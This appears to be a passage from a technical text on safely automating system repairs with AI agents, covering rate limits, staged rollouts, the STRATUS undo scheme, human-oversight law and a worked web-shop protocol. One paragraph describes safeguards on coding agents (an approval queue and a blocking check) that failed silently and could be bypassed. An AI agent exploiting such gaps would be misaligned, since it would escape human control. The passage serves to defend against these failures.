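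*ANI-Gamut* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks. Higher-level commands made the agents more reliable but did not change how often they harmed other users. Strict separation between customers' networks limited the damage, whichever commands the agents used. This was a small pilot with at most 20 runs per setting, but it offers some evidence for isolating systems from one another as well as limiting what an agent can do, rather than relying on better commands alone.

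### Rate limits

Even a good repair can do harm if a system repeats it too often. *Pilot Execution* (Li, Cai and Lou, 2026) describes a failure in the database HBase. One server crashed while reading a damaged file, so the database moved its work to another server. That server read the same file and crashed too, and repeating the move would eventually have brought down every server.

A rate limit can break this loop. If two servers crash on the same piece of work, the system should stop moving it and call an engineer. Some data will stay unavailable, but the other servers will keep running.

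Limits should also account for spare capacity. Google's system checks that enough capacity remains before it moves traffic away from a group of machines. Moving that traffic might be safe at night but dangerous at a regional peak. If a shop needs seven of its twelve servers, automatic failover should never remove more than five. But if six servers actually fail, this limit keeps one broken server in use until a person intervenes.

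Retries need a limit as well. The web shop's database can answer 300 requests a second, and customers send 250. With up to two retries per request, the safe load was only 100. If the shop caps retries at 10% of normal requests, the formula from Huang and colleagues gives:

safe load = 300 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 273 requests a second

When traffic is at its usual level, retries alone can no longer keep the shop overloaded, but some requests that another retry would have saved will now fail.

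### Testing a repair before relying on it

Li and colleagues studied 75 serious recovery failures in eight widely used systems. Automatic recovery accounted for 61% and manual recovery for 39%. About 63% were avoidable with small changes, such as slowing the recovery down or reordering its steps, which suggests that a preview would often show engineers something useful to change. The study doesn't show how often recovery fails, because the researchers looked only for failed recoveries.

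They built a tool that runs such a preview in the live system. It sends a marked repair along the same path as a real one but diverts any changes to temporary copies. It detected 17 of 20 real recovery failures that the researchers had reproduced, while four other methods together detected nine. After seeing the results, the researchers could adjust 14 of the 20 recoveries to avoid the failure. The preview added about 18% to the length of recoveries that took more than 10 seconds, and a few seconds to shorter ones. It missed one failure because the problem built up only over many recoveries, and a preview of a single recovery could not reveal it.

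Another method is to apply a change in stages. Cloudflare already released new software first to its employees and then to a growing share of customers, and automatically reversed the release if something went wrong. *Code Orange* promised the same process for changes to settings, which had triggered both outages.

Staging delays a good repair. Suppose 5% of repairs are bad, a bad one costs £200,000 if it reaches every server, and staging catches 80% of them in time:

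average saving = 5% × 80% × £200,000 = £8,000 per repair

If staging adds four minutes to an outage that costs £1,000 a minute, the delay costs £4,000, which is worth it only if a failed repair would cost at least £100,000.

The first stage can also miss the problem. Li and colleagues found that some failures appeared only if the test group happened to include a particular server. In one case, a failed test on one server spread to the others.

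Killswitches need tests under the conditions in which people will use them, as Cloudflare's December outage showed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes two of its author's own safeguards that failed silently. An approval queue let scripts bypass it when some components were missing, and a check that was supposed to block code changes stopped working when it could not find a program it needed. To test for such failures, a team can remove these components in an isolated copy of the system, reject an action and confirm that it does not happen. The team can also stop an agent just after it makes a payment but before it records the payment, when a restarted agent is most likely to pay again.

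### How STRATUS undoes failed repairs

STRATUS makes undo part of every repair. It measures the severity of a failure by adding up alarms, broken service targets and unhealthy machines, with a weight for each. A repair then goes through four steps:

1. The system records the current state and severity.
2. The repair agent carries out a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. The system measures the severity again.
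4. If the severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, severity starts at 15. The agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it, which raises severity to 30. The undo agent then restores the old version, and severity returns to 15. The rule compares severity only at the start and the end, because a good repair may have to make things worse temporarily. For example, another plan moves work off a faulty machine, which raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9.

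The system rejects commands it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones. If an agent tries to delete a file, for example, the system moves it to a backup location.

In the tests, STRATUS fixed nine of the 13 failures when it undid the previous attempt before retrying, but only three when it retried without undoing. Failed repairs seem to have left the system under repair harder to fix. The full version of STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with 1.2 minutes when it made only one attempt.

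The tests were small and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS fixed nine, eight of them because restarting a component happened to remove the simulated fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not fix a real fault, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

### Where undo fails

STRATUS's guarantee assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that nobody else changes the system in the meantime. Many real repairs break one of these assumptions.

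An email can't be unsent. A company can refund a payment, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. Even if an undo returns the system to its earlier state, customers have already experienced the failures that came before it. In the example above, they used a service at a severity of 30 for a while.

Undo can also erase other people's work. If the web shop restores its database at 8:10 to its 8:00 state, it loses every order placed in between. Undoing only the agent's own changes avoids this, unless customers' orders already depend on them.

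Restoring the old settings does not end a self-sustaining overload either, because the queue remains and the database's memory is still empty. The earlier version may also be unsafe, as it was at Knight Capital.

The severity measure may not detect the damage. If a repair makes the shop sell every item for £1, its machines stay healthy and its customers are unlikely to complain, so the change would stay in place under STRATUS's rule. The web shop would have to add business measures, such as average order value, and keep checking after the repair.

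A delay can make some actions easier to undo. For example, the shop could hold outgoing payments for ten minutes or keep deleted files for a month. Actions that can't be delayed or reversed need a person's approval first.

### What current rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or manage critical infrastructure. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reject its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Providers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not set a response time for people who take over or list what a handoff must contain.

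The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the start of these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The requirements probably wouldn't cover the web shop's repair agent.

UN Regulation 157 is much more specific but covers only automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on certain roads at up to 130 km/h. When the driver has to take over, the system must issue a takeover request and keep driving in the meantime. If the driver has not responded within four seconds, the system must strengthen the warning. If the driver still does not take over, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the first request before beginning this manoeuvre, unless a severe failure makes it necessary sooner.

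The regulation thus has a default action for when a driver never responds, which many agent systems lack. But Eriksson and Stanton's simulator experiment showed that ten seconds is not enough for every driver.

California's newest rules focus on robotaxis that get in the way. *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) reports that Assembly Bill 1777 lets police cite a manufacturer for a driverless car's traffic violation. It also gives a company two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid an emergency area after emergency officials send a message. *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a newer law, Senate Bill 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires companies to provide stronger operator support from 2028.

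The 30-minute limit would have covered the ambulance that Waymo's cars delayed by 40 minutes in the blackout, if one car caused the whole delay. A 25-minute delay could be fatal but would bring no fine under that provision. The two-minute rule deals with the problem earlier, but only if a company can still reach its cars and emergency officials know which area to close.

### The web shop's protocol

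The shop caps retries at 10% of normal requests, and its database checks fencing tokens. The backup agent can cancel a query, but only an engineer can approve a restart.

At 8:00 on a busy evening, the primary agent starts a slow query for a stock report. At 8:04 the backup agent detects that the query has made no progress, though customers' requests are still as fast as usual. Based on the shop's records, the query has a 30% chance of finishing in the next minute. Cancelling it would cost £200 in lost work, and each minute's delay costs £20. Waiting a minute would save £60 on average (30% of £200), which is more than the £20 cost of the delay, so the backup agent waits. The query finishes at 8:06.

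It would have stopped waiting if customers' requests had slowed down or if the chance of finishing in the next minute had fallen below 10%. The shop records the wait and its result, which improves the estimate for next time.

Now suppose that the query instead takes up so much of the database that it can answer only 240 requests a second, while customers send 250. A queue starts to form, and the shop acts:

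1. **Safe state:** The load limiter admits at most 220 requests a second, including retries, and asks the other customers to wait. The queue starts to shrink.
2. **Escalation:** The monitoring system combines the alarms from the database, checkout and stock control into one call to the on-call engineer. If she does not answer in three minutes, it calls a second engineer.
3. **Authority:** The control service tells the database to accept only token 9 and gives that token to the backup agent. The primary agent still has token 8, so it can no longer retry the query.
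4. **Handoff:** The primary agent's record shows one query running and four failed retries. The backup agent checks the database and finds two copies of the query. It states its plan to cancel both, and a program confirms that the plan breaks no rules.
5. **Action:** The query only reads data, so cancelling it cannot leave a change half finished. A preview shows that no customer will lose a connection. The backup agent cancels one copy, checks the result and then cancels the other.
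6. **Check:** The backup agent waits two minutes. If the database can again answer 300 requests a second, the limiter gradually admits more customers. The primary agent gets a new token only after someone has removed the faulty query from its task.

If cancelling the query doesn't work and neither engineer has answered, the backup agent leaves the limiter on and keeps calling them. The shop turns away at least 12% of requests, but the database is stable and the backup agent doesn't have permission to restart it.

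The engineer answers at 8:20 and considers a restart. It would empty the database's memory and halve its speed for a while, so the safe load would fall:

safe load after a restart = 300 ÷ (1.1 × 2) ≈ 136 requests a second

If she restarts now, the limiter will at first have to admit no more than about 130 requests a second and turn away nearly half the shop's customers until the memory refills. By midnight, customers usually send fewer than 100 requests a second, so a restart would turn them away only during the minute the database is down. She checks that the limiter is holding and compares the orders she would lose by waiting until midnight with those she would lose by restarting now. If the limiter is turning away only a few customers, she should wait.
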